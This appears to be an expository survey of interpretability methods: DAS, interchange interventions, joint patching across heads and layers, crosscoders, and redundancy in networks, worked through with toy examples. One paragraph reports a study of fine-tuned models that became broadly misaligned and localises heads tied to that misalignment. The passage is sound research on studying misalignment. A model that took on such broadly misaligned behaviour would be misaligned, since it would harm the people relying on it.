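BERT can still be said to have an entailment variable. A value map may merge all pairs of words that have the same effect downstream, and the merged variable is then exactly "entails or doesn't". The algorithm with that variable passed every swap. However, the claim that BERT had already computed the relation at that site does not hold. Perfect IIA can therefore fail to show whether a subspace contains one variable or two, even when the network has no redundancy.

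### Learning the number of dimensions

In DAS, the researcher has to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. Trying every possible number for a representation with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation.

The difficulty is that gradient descent cannot adjust a whole number a little at a time. Boundless DAS therefore gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and swaps it only to that degree. A coordinate with a weight of 0.7 becomes 70 percent source and 30 percent base. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between the boundaries b₁ and b₂, coordinate k has the weight

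σ((k − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − k)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The boundaries can take fractional values, so gradient descent can slide them. The number β controls how sharp the edges are, and the program lowers it during training. Consider the upper edge alone, with b₂ = 3. At β = 1, coordinate 2 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 4 a weight of 0.27. At β = 0.1 the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. By the end, nearly every coordinate is either in or out, and the final evaluation rounds the weights to exactly 0 or 1.

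Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. To their knowledge, this was the first application of causal abstraction to a general-purpose language model. Each prompt contained a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. It was right 85 percent of the time. The table gives the best IIA for each of four candidate algorithms, along with the approximate score of a random rotation.

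| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A score of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a random rotation scores 0.60. The algorithms with boundary checks score about 0.4 higher than random rotations, while the other two score only about 0.1 higher. The alignments also carried over to new conditions. A rotation trained on one price range scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on a different range. When Wu and colleagues changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "true" and "false", the IIA for the two boundary checks fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

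Each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the representation. For Alpaca that is still about 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions, which is a lot for the answer to a yes-or-no question. Alpaca may spread the answer widely, or the search may have included dimensions that do nothing. Or the subspace may be another data structure. If it held both the amount and the lower bound, swapping it would carry over the result of the comparison, just as swapping two words carried over entailment. The main IIA scores can't distinguish these possibilities. Wu and colleagues write that even an IIA of 100 percent would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". A low IIA doesn't prove that the variable is absent either, since the network might represent it nonlinearly or the researcher might have tried the wrong algorithms.

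Scores between chance and 100 percent are even harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 small on a logic task whose answer is "(A and B) or C", where each of A, B and C is true half the time. At one site, DAS appeared to find the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into two groups within which swaps almost always worked, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true.

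When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a subspace that carries only C looks as if it carries the answer. Swapping in the source's value for such a subspace gives the wrong output when the source's C is false and the two inputs differ on "A and B", which happens with probability ½ × (2 × ¼ × ¾), or about 0.19. The expected IIA is therefore about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. This suggests that the subspace carried C fairly cleanly, rather than a noisy version of the final answer.

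### The case for individual neurons

DAS assumes that concepts need not line up with individual neurons. In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed, which might seem to make DAS's rotations unnecessary.

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. Chris Potts, one of the inventors of DAS, considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review.

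The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues has firmer evidence. They wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model and gave them to a judge model, which could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or a random one. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. Together, these findings make a good case that most feed-forward neurons in current models have a describable function. The rotated network for p and q, in which every neuron mixes two variables, is probably not typical of these models.

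But a concept can be spread across many neurons even when each neuron has one job. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the output. It does so both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so it takes part in recalling two unrelated facts. Each fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent something related to it, so Shone and Dunlap call facts distributed but still readable.

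A made-up network shows how both can be true. It has four neurons, each of which is 1 for a single city (Paris, Lyon, Berlin or Munich) and 0 otherwise. The next layer computes

F = Paris + Lyon − Berlin − Munich

and answers "France" if F is positive and "Germany" if F is negative. Nobody could ask for cleaner neurons, but no single neuron is the country variable. With Berlin as the base and Paris as the source, swapping only the Paris neuron gives F = 1 − 1 = 0, which is no answer at all. Swapping all four gives F = 1, as it should. So does a distributed interchange along the direction (½, ½, −½, −½), though it leaves the neurons at (½, ½, ½, −½), a pattern that no city produces.

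The best measurement of this in a real model comes from Arora and colleagues, who looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The concept has only two values, but it is carried by about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model's preference for the right verb stayed almost intact when they set all other feed-forward neurons to their average values, and almost vanished when they set only these 200 to their averages. Two hundred is a tiny share of the model's neurons, so the result supports the view that neurons are a sparse way to describe the computation.

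Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons, about 286,000 per token in the largest Gemma 3 model that inneratom-ai tested, but that count covers every concept the model is using at that token.

If most neurons serve one function, though, a researcher may be able to select the right ones without a rotation. The country variable above fits a localist alignment that assigns it four neurons, and the grammatical variable might fit one that assigns it 200. Arora and colleagues tested their neurons by ablation, which doesn't show whether swapping their activations would make the model follow a particular algorithm. Comparing the IIA of DAS with that of a search over sets of neurons in the same feed-forward layer would be fairer than the 2023 comparison with adjacent neurons.

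That comparison would not resolve the question for the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues applied DAS. Inside a feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which can favor aligning concepts with individual neurons. Arora and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. The coordinates of the block's output are weighted mixtures of its neurons and have no such special status. When Arora and colleagues looked for the grammar circuit in those output coordinates, they needed about 100 times as many coordinates as neurons. The residual stream is a running sum of such outputs, so it has no neurons for a concept to align with. Even if every neuron in the model represented exactly one concept, researchers would still have to look for directions in the residual stream.

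## Variables carried by several heads, layers or token positions

Standard DAS searches one vector at a time, at one layer and one token position. If a variable is split across several vectors, all of these searches can fail to find it even though the network represents it.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search for the carry variable in two versions of a language model that worked through four-digit arithmetic problems column by column. The search covered four layers and two token positions, and the best of these eight sites was tested on 64 new pairs of problems. The interchange intervention produced the exact answer required by the changed carry in one pair for the first version and eight for the second. These low counts may mean that the carry was spread over several sites, but the models may also have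 encoded it nonlinearly or not represented it at all.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables and circuits in language models, reports the same ambiguity in two-digit addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers when the base and source differed only in the carry, but it failed with random pairs. When only the carry differs, the tens digit of the answer always changes with it, so DAS had probably found that digit instead.

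### Contributions that add up downstream

A variable split across several heads is easy to handle if the heads all write to the same token position, because the residual stream adds up their outputs. Suppose three heads, in layers 5, 6 and 7, help a model choose between "is" and "are". They all write along the same direction v, and a later layer chooses "are" if the total along v is positive.

| | Head in layer 5 | Head in layer 6 | Head in layer 7 | Total along v |
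|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (singular subject) | −2 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Source (plural subject) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Base with the first head swapped | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Base with v swapped after layer 7 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Swapping only the first head leaves the model's output favoring neither answer. Swapping the direction v in the residual stream after layer 7 replaces the whole total, so ordinary DAS finds the variable at that single site even when the contributing heads are unknown.

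Swapping a single residual-stream vector can replace the summed output of several heads only if the swap occurs after all the heads and before every component that uses the sum. If a block in layer 6 responds to the first head, a swap after layer 7 is too late to change that response. The heads must also write to the same token position. If one writes at the subject and another at the end of the sentence, no single vector contains both contributions.

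### Complete and partial cuts

How much can a single position contain? Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure this with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a site from the source run and involves no learning. Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Switching the whole input from base to source changes z by

T = z(source) − z(base),

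which they call the total effect. Whole-state patching at a site changes z by some amount G, and the comparison of G with T depends on whether the site is a cut. A cut is a site whose states determine the output, given only things that the two runs share, such as the weights and the number of tokens. A complete cut is one of two things:

- all token positions of one layer, provided that the two inputs have the same length and their tokens line up;
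- the readout, which is the last layer's output at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

A partial cut is a part of a layer, such as one position, that does not determine the output by itself.

At a complete cut, G always equals T. After the swap, the site holds exactly the states of the source run, and everything downstream depends only on those states and on what the runs share, so the model must give the source run's output. This holds for any network and any variable, so a successful whole-state patch at a complete cut doesn't show where a variable is. Only swapping part of the state can show that. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping a learned part often moves the output further than swapping the whole state, which raises doubts about whether the network or the search produces the effect.

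At a partial cut, the model also uses positions that still hold base values. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." In the source, negative words replace the adjective and the verb, and z compares "terrible" with "great". Patching all positions of layer 2 gives T, but patching either word alone shifts the answer only about half as much.

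A partial cut can also give more than T. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb together gave 120 percent of T at layer 14 and 122 percent at layer 15, although the other six models that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested on this task stayed at or below 100 percent. This can happen when a later position offsets part of the two words' effect. Suppose that z = 1.2w − 0.2c, where w is the contribution of the two words and c is that of the later position. If both are 0 on the base and 1 on the source, T is 1, but swapping only w gives 1.2. A score near or above 100 percent at a partial cut therefore doesn't show that the site contains everything relevant.

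### Best context

Patching one position at a time can also hide a contribution completely. Suppose a model calls a film "terrible" only if both the adjective and the verb are negative. If both are positive in the original review, patching in the negative version of either one alone changes nothing, but patching in both makes the model call the film "terrible".

To catch such cases, Tanyel and Ayvaz measure a site in its best context. For a site c and another region r of the same layer, they compare

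- G(c), the effect of patching c alone, with
- G(c and r) − G(r), the effect that c adds when r is patched too.

They try every other region of the sentence as r, choose the option with the largest effect, and call the result G\*. They choose on training pairs and measure the effect on separate test pairs, so that a lucky choice does not inflate the score. In the example, the adjective's effect rises from 0 to T − 0 = T. The verb's effect also rises to T, so best-context effects do not add up to the total.

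In real models, the second region made little difference. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters, covering 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. Where the best context included a second region, that region raised the measured effect by a median of only 0.002T. At 4,630 sites, about a quarter, whole-state patching had no clearly positive effect even in the best context.

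This is decent evidence that variables in these tasks rarely need exactly two regions of one layer to act together, but it doesn't cover larger groups. If the model needed three negative words, swapping any two would change nothing, and the best context would miss all three. G\* also pairs regions only within one layer and patches only the last token of each region, so it would miss a variable held jointly by an early layer at one position and a later layer at another.

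### Swapping several sites together

The general remedy is a joint interchange, which replaces the values at several sites in the same run. All the new values come from ordinary runs on the sources, which matters when one site is downstream of another. If a researcher swaps only a head in layer 7, the heads in layer 8 recompute their outputs from a mixture of base and source, whereas also swapping a head in layer 8 replaces that head's recomputed output with its source value.

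DAS can be extended to several sites by joining their vectors into one long vector. Mueller and colleagues learn only the directions to be swapped, since the search doesn't need a full rotation. For 32 directions over all token positions of a small language model, this means learning about 4 million numbers instead of 15.4 billion. Using the same direction at every position reduces the number further, but assumes that the model encodes the variable in the same way at each position.

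The best-documented joint search in *MIB* concerns indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified four attention heads in GPT-2 small (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, numbered by layer and head) that make the model less likely to answer with the subject. These heads seem to carry two signals, one for the subject's name and one for its position (whether it was the first or second name).

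Mueller and colleagues turned this into a high-level model that predicts how much the network prefers the indirect object, measured as a difference between the two names' scores:

preference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal.

Each signal is normally 1, or −1 if an interchange has reversed it. The predicted preference is therefore 2.82 with no intervention, 1.29 if only the name signal is reversed, −1.19 if only the position signal is reversed and −2.73 if both are.

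*MIB* uses mean squared error between the predicted and actual preference for this task instead of IIA, because the prediction is a number and not a word. Lower is better. The table gives the lowest error for each number of whole heads, and the error for DAS, applied to the outputs of the four heads with 32 dimensions per variable.

| What is swapped | Lowest error for position | Lowest error for name |
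|---|---|---|
| One whole head | 5.81 (8.6) | 2.80 (7.9) |
| Two whole heads | 3.00 (8.6, 8.10) | 3.28 (7.3, 7.9) |
| Three whole heads | 2.45 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6) | 6.79 (7.3, 7.9, 8.10) |
| Subspace found by DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Swapping more heads cuts the error for the position signal by more than half, so several heads clearly carry this variable. For the name signal, swapping more heads raises the error, because it also brings in more of the position signal, which should have stayed at its base value. DAS can leave the position signal out of the swap, which probably explains why it helps more with the name than with the position.

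When working with whole heads, Mueller and colleagues assign heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 to the position variable and head 8.10 to the name variable. Head 7.9 alone has a slightly lower error for the name than 8.10 (2.80 against 2.82), but it is already assigned to position, and cells cannot overlap.

Even the lowest errors are large. An error of 2.08 means that predictions are typically off by about 1.4, while reversing the name should change the preference by only about 1.5. Some of this error may come from the high-level model, which predicts the same preference for every sentence. The results support the idea that different heads play different roles, but the abstraction is far from exact.

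The benchmark's follow-up competition added little on this point. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part on locating variables, and that its gains came from better ways of transforming activation vectors, including nonlinear ones.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) patches attention heads from fine-tuned models into the original model. The fine-tuned models had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data about medicine, finance or sports. For each one, researchers ranked 368 heads by patching them one at a time, then patched the top five together. This moved the original model's internal state towards a direction associated with misalignment about 6 to 17 times as far as patching a random set of heads did. However, the comparison used only one random set and measured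 this internal shift rather than any change in behaviour. Ranking heads one at a time can also miss heads that have an effect only in combination.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, choose a group of neurons jointly, where a "neuron" is a single coordinate of an attention head's output. They start with the neurons whose usual activation differences should help most with a task, then repeatedly re-estimate which neurons to intervene on and how strongly, with the other interventions in place. Intervening on 64 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B raised average accuracy on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from 0.02 to 0.89. Accuracy reached only 0.66 without the repeated re-estimation and with the same strength for every neuron.

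The experiments also show why single-neuron tests can mislead. Some of the neurons with the largest predicted benefit made the right answer less likely, and the best intervention strength differed between neurons in different layers. Spreading a small intervention over many layers worked much better than confining it to one, but with 64 or more neurons, a single layer was enough.

Because this method adds fixed amounts to activations instead of swapping in values from a source input, it shows that a group of neurons can trigger a behaviour, but not that they carry a particular variable when the model performs the task normally.

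### One variable relayed through layers

Sometimes a model passes a variable from one site to the next. To answer a multiple-choice question, for example, a model has to work out which option is right and then retrieve its letter. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS could isolate the position of the right option in Gemma 2 2B's middle layers, first at the token for the correct letter and later at the last token of the prompt. The best site gave an IIA of 93 percent.

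Let V1 be the early stage, V2 the late stage and x the quantity they carry. In a pure relay, V1 = x, V2 = V1, and the output depends only on V2. If x = 1 on the base and x = 5 on the source, replacing the base's V1 with the source's also sets V2 to 5, and replacing V2 directly gives the same output. Each stage therefore passes the interchange test alone, unlike the heads in the earlier example, whose contributions had to be swapped together. We can reasonably call V1 and V2 one variable at two times. The alignment may put both in one cell or leave one out as an unnecessary intermediate step.

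The two stages are harder to treat as one variable if something other than the later stage also uses the early one. Suppose the network has two outputs, P = V1 and Q = V2. Swapping V1 now gives P = 5 and Q = 5, but swapping V2 gives P = 1 and Q = 5. A high-level model with a single variable for x still works if that variable's cell is V1 alone or V1 and V2 together, but not if it is V2 alone. Predicting what happens when only V2 changes requires a separate variable for each stage.

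An early site may also hold only one of the inputs to the later variable. In the logic task "(A and B) or C", Li and colleagues found a near-perfect match for "A and B" in layer 7 of GPT-2 small and a weaker one in layer 5, three tokens earlier. When they sorted the inputs by where swaps worked, they found that the weaker site tracked A rather than a faint early copy of "A and B". Similarly, in the film review, the adjective and the verb each account for about half the effect at layer 2, and the last word carries the combined sentiment only in later layers.

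Passing the interchange test at two sites doesn't prove that one supplies the other, since both could receive x separately from the input. Geiger and colleagues' recursive interchange, which takes its values from a run that already contains an intervention, can separate the two cases:

1. Run the base with V1 taken from the source, and record V2.
2. Run the base again with V1 untouched, and insert the recorded V2.

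If V2 relays V1, the recorded value is 5, and the second run's output matches the source. If V2 gets x by an independent route, the recorded value is still 1, and the output does not change.

### How merging stages can create a cycle

Putting several stages into one cell causes trouble when another high-level variable lies between them. Take a chain V1 → W → V2, with

V1 = x, W = V1 + 1, V2 = 2W,

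and let V2 be the output. On x = 3 the values are 3, 4 and 8, and on x = 5 they are 5, 6 and 12. Now merge V1 and V2 into a single variable V\*, and keep W separate. A merged variable takes over the causes and effects of all its members. V\* is therefore a cause of W, because W depends on V1, and also an effect of W, because V2 depends on W. The chain has become the cycle V\* → W → V\*, although the network itself has no loops.

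The cycle causes no problem as long as V\* keeps both numbers as its value. Swapping in V\* = (5, 12) gives W = 6 and an output of 12, as in the source run. The cycle does cause a problem when a value map reduces each pair to the one quantity the pair is supposed to represent, so that (3, 8) becomes 3 and (5, 12) becomes 5. Setting W to 10 in the base run leaves V1 at 3 but raises V2 to 20. No input produces the pair (3, 20), so the map doesn't define a value of V\* for it.

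Putting W in the cell too would remove the cycle, but W would no longer be a separate variable. Keeping the early and late stages as two variables would also remove it. A third option is to accept the cycle, since Geiger and colleagues allow cyclic models and note that abstraction generally creates them. But cyclic equations may have no solution (A = B + 1 and B = A) or many (A = B and B = A), whereas an acyclic model always has exactly one.

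Geiger and colleagues illustrate the cyclic option with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The list (3, 2, 1) becomes (2, 1, 3) after one pass and (1, 2, 3) after two. They merge all the passes for each place in the list into one variable, whose value is that place's history. The first place has the history 2, 1, 1, … and the second has 1, 2, 2, …. These histories depend on each other because the passes repeatedly compare the two places. Keeping only the number each history settles on removes the cycle and leaves a model that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one.

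A cycle could easily arise among the heads in GPT-2, because a head in layer 8 can respond to the output of a head in layer 7. If a researcher assigned heads 7.3 and 8.6 to the position signal and heads 7.9 and 8.10 to the name, position could influence name through 7.3 and 8.10, and name could influence position through 7.9 and 8.6. A cycle can't arise under Mueller and colleagues' assignment, because the only name head is in layer 8 and no position head comes after it.

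### Features learned across layers

All these methods except the additive one start from a proposed variable. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, find recurring patterns across layers without one. They extend sparse autoencoders, which find such patterns in a single layer.

A crosscoder takes the activations a₁, …, a_L of L layers at one token position and computes a single list of features:

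f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + … + E_L a_L + c).

It then reconstructs each layer l from the same list as D_l f + c_l. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the reconstructions accurate while keeping few features active at a time. Each feature has a separate direction in each layer, so a concept that persists through ten layers can be one feature even if the network rotates it between layers, whereas separate autoencoders would probably represent it as ten features.

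Cross-layer transcoders, which followed in 2025, model the network's computation as well as its activations. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and later ones. A single feature can therefore represent a step that the network carries out over several layers.

These features are useful candidates for relayed variables, but training groups activations by how well they can be reconstructed together, and those groups may not match the activations' causal roles. Two quantities that always change together in the training data, as the carry and the tens digit did in some of *MIB*'s pairs, could end up as one feature. A researcher would still need to interchange the feature's parts across layers and compare the result with a high-level model. The interchange should set each layer's part to its source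 value. Adding the difference at every layer would count earlier changes repeatedly, because the residual stream already carries them forward.

Results from single layers are a reason for caution about crosscoders. To locate the variable for a city's country in Gemma 2 2B, Mueller and colleagues selected the most useful features of a sparse autoencoder and reached an IIA of 56 percent at the best layer. Selecting ordinary coordinates of the activation vector gave 65 percent, and DAS gave 67 percent. Crosscoders might do better on variables that span layers, but they have the same weakness as sparse autoencoders, because they are also trained without reference to the variable in question.

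## Redundant copies and backups: definitions and small test networks

The three heads that helped a model choose between "is" and "are" each did part of one job. A network can also hold more than one complete copy of a variable, or contain a backup component that stays inactive until another fails. Researchers call all of these arrangements "redundancy", but the same intervention can affect them differently.

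### Four arrangements

- In a shared code, a variable depends on several parts jointly and no part suffices. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, gives the example of two coin flips. Together they settle whether the number of heads is even, but one coin alone gives no information about it.
- Additive contributions each move the output by some amount, as the three heads did.
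- In overdetermination, several causes are active at once and each would suffice for the effect.
- In preemption, one cause does the work while a second stands ready to do it if the first fails.

A shared code is the opposite of redundancy, because damage to any part destroys the message. Turning over either coin always changes the answer, so intervening on one coin at a time is enough to find both.

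Philosophers normally reserve the word for the last two cases. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, follows David Lewis in calling causes redundant if each would have produced the effect without the others. The case is overdetermination if the causes are on a par, and preemption if only one of them actually produces the effect.

The usual example involves two children throwing rocks at a bottle. In Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy throws a split second before Billy, and her rock shatters the bottle before his arrives, which makes it a case of preemption. In Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), they throw at the same time, which makes it overdetermination. In both versions, the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw.

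### What single-part interventions miss

Most causal methods in interpretability rely on a counterfactual test, in which a part counts as a cause if changing it changes the effect. Mueller points out that this test fails when Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing just one of the throws doesn't save the bottle, so the test implies that neither throw broke it.

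The same thing happens in a network when a later neuron saturates. Suppose that neuron's activation is σ(10(A₁ + A₂) − 5), where σ is the sigmoid and A₁ and A₂ are each 0 or 1. When both are 1, the activation is almost exactly 1. Removing either one lowers it only to 0.993, but removing both lowers it to 0.007. A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time would probably discard both.

Two parts can also look like copies because the dataset is narrow. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help predict the name of a country. The neurons are interchangeable on texts that always contain both kinds of term, but more varied texts would reveal the difference between them.

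Testing every combination of parts would find all the redundant causes, but 100 parts have about 10³⁰ combinations. Mueller therefore suggests using a greedy search, which adds one part at a time, and several kinds of intervention.

However, Mueller notes that when several parts of a network push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each part still makes a measurable difference and a researcher can find it. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

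Whether effects are additive or overdetermining can depend on what the researcher measures. Suppose a model scores the right answer 2.5 points above the wrong one, and patching any one of six neurons lowers that margin by 1. Patching any three lowers the margin to −0.5 and flips the answer, so the six neurons contain two separate trios that can each flip it. The six effects on the margin are additive, but no single patch changes the answer, and patching all six overdetermines the flip. Schaffer calls such cases quantitative overdetermination and borrows the philosopher J. L. Mackie's example of a sledgehammer that flattens a chestnut when part of the hammer-head would have been enough.

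This happens in real models too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, patched every subset of selected groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The effects on the margin were close to additive, but in many cases subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is calculated from the answers alone, so it can miss contributions that are visible in the margin.

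Philosophers have had a similar argument about the rocks that break the window. Martin Bunzl held that overdetermination never really occurs, because each rock slightly changes how the window breaks. Schaffer replied that this standard is too strict, since a dog baying in the distance would then be a cause of a murder if the sound made a tiny difference to how the murder happened. Interpretability researchers make a comparable choice when they set the smallest effect they will count.

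### Two copies and an "or"

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains about the simplest possible network with overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1, and

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

The high-level model copies X into a single variable V and outputs V. The table shows what happens when A alone, or both A and B, take their values from the source.

| Base X | Source X | Required output | Y with A swapped | Y with A and B swapped |
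|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping A gives an IIA of 75 percent over all four input pairs, but only 50 percent on the two pairs whose inputs differ. Swapping both copies gives 100 percent. The two copies together, {A, B}, therefore score higher on the interchange test than either copy alone.

Circuit discovery methods, which look for the parts of a network responsible for a task, often use a different test, called faithfulness. A circuit is faithful if the network behaves the same when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Here, setting B to 0 leaves Y = A = X, so the circuit {A} is faithful. The circuits {B} and {A, B} are also faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

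A natural response is to prefer the smallest faithful circuit, but {A} and {B} are equally small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a short proof that no better notion of simplicity will help:

1. Exchange the names A and B throughout the three equations. The result is the same network.
2. The exchange turns the circuit {A} into the circuit {B}.
3. So any score that doesn't depend on the names must give both circuits the same value.

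This argument does not apply to the pair {A, B}, because the exchange leaves the pair unchanged. But ordinary runs do not provide enough evidence for a researcher to select it. The next table compares the full network with each one-part circuit when the researcher also sets A or B by hand. Each entry gives the output for X = 0 and then for X = 1. Interventions on parts outside a circuit do not affect its output, because those parts are already fixed at 0.

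| Intervention | Full network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A set to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B set to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B set to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each one-part circuit gives a wrong output for two of the four interventions, while {A, B} matches the network on all four. These are ordinary interchange interventions, since setting A to 1 gives it the value it has on a source input with X = 1. When they haven't been run, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting that either pathway suffices instead of picking one. It also warns that the example is easy because we know where the copies are. In a large network, where a pathway may be redundant only in some contexts, finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem.

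Philosophers disagree about whether overdetermining causes are causes individually or only collectively. Lewis and Mackie favoured the collective view. Schaffer argues that each rock is a cause in its own right, partly because knowing about one throw is enough to predict and explain the broken window, and partly because each thrower is to blame. In the network, knowing A is also enough to predict Y, but only the pair passes every swap.

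### Copying a value in and copying it out

Swapping A worked in one direction but not the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat the two directions as separate tests. The tests use a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which does not.

- Denoising copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the value was sufficient to restore it.
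- Noising copies a value from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour disappears, the clean value was necessary to maintain it.

The clean input is X = 1, so the behaviour of interest is an output of 1. The table compares three ways of combining the copies A and B when the researcher swaps only A.

| Y | Denoising A (base 0, source 1) | Noising A (base 1, source 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the high-level model | 1 | 0 |
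| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the "or" network, denoising detects each copy, because one clean copy restores the output, but noising detects neither. In the "and" network, noising detects each copy and denoising detects neither. If the network averages the copies, both tests detect a partial effect. The "or" and "and" networks have the same IIA for A, 75 percent over all pairs and 50 percent on pairs that differ, so a researcher who reports only the average IIA cannot tell the two networks apart.

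The labels depend on which input is clean. If X = 0 is clean, the behaviour is an output of 0, and "A or B" produces it only when A and B are both 0. Corrupting either copy destroys the behaviour, and if both are corrupted, restoring only one does not bring it back, so the same network behaves like an "and".

Jansma's decomposition quantifies this. Let p be the share of inputs with X = 1. In the "or" network, setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises the average output by 1 − p, because A makes a difference only when B is 0. Setting both copies to 1 instead of 0 raises it by 1. Jansma calls 1 − p of this causal power redundant, because either copy alone provides it, and the remaining p synergistic, because it requires both. The causal power is therefore 90 percent redundant if 10 percent of inputs have X = 1, but only 10 percent redundant if 90 percent do. Jansma derives these figures for an "or"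 with independent inputs, but the calculation is the same for two copies. When the inputs are two fair coins and the output is whether the number of heads is even, setting one coin has no average effect, so the causal power is entirely synergistic. A network's redundancy therefore depends on its inputs as well as its wiring.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues search for important connections once by noising and once by denoising, then compare the results. They classify connections found only by noising as "and", those found only by denoising as "or", and those found by both as "adder", meaning that the contributions add up.

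They checked this classification in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the indirect object. Removing one "or" connection into a component had little effect on the model's output. Removing one "and" connection had about the same effect as removing two, while removing two "adder" connections had a much larger effect than removing one. This is decent evidence that language models contain "or" structures. But Chen and colleagues found that the "or" connections mostly come from components with the same function, and they describe them as backup paths. These connections may therefore be cases of preemption rather than the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller was looking for.

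The classification is also incomplete, as they acknowledge, because a network can combine its parts in other ways, such as a majority vote among copies, which both tests miss.

### Three copies and a majority vote

Consider a made-up network with three copies of X, in which the output is whatever value at least two copies have:

C₁ = C₂ = C₃ = X, Y = majority of C₁, C₂ and C₃.

| Copies swapped | Base 0, source 1 | Base 1, source 0 | IIA on all pairs | IIA on pairs that differ |
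|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required output | 1 | 0 | | |
| Any one | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Any two | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Swapping one copy never changes the output, because the other two still form a majority. The 50 percent comes entirely from pairs where base and source are the same. Neither noising nor denoising detects any individual copy, so someone who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that the network doesn't represent X in any of them.

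Interchange interventions on any two of the three copies give a perfect IIA, as do interventions on all three. The smallest adequate site could be {C₁, C₂}, {C₁, C₃} or {C₂, C₃}, and the argument from exchanging names again rules out a principled choice among them. This makes the case harder than the "or" network, where interchange interventions singled out the pair.

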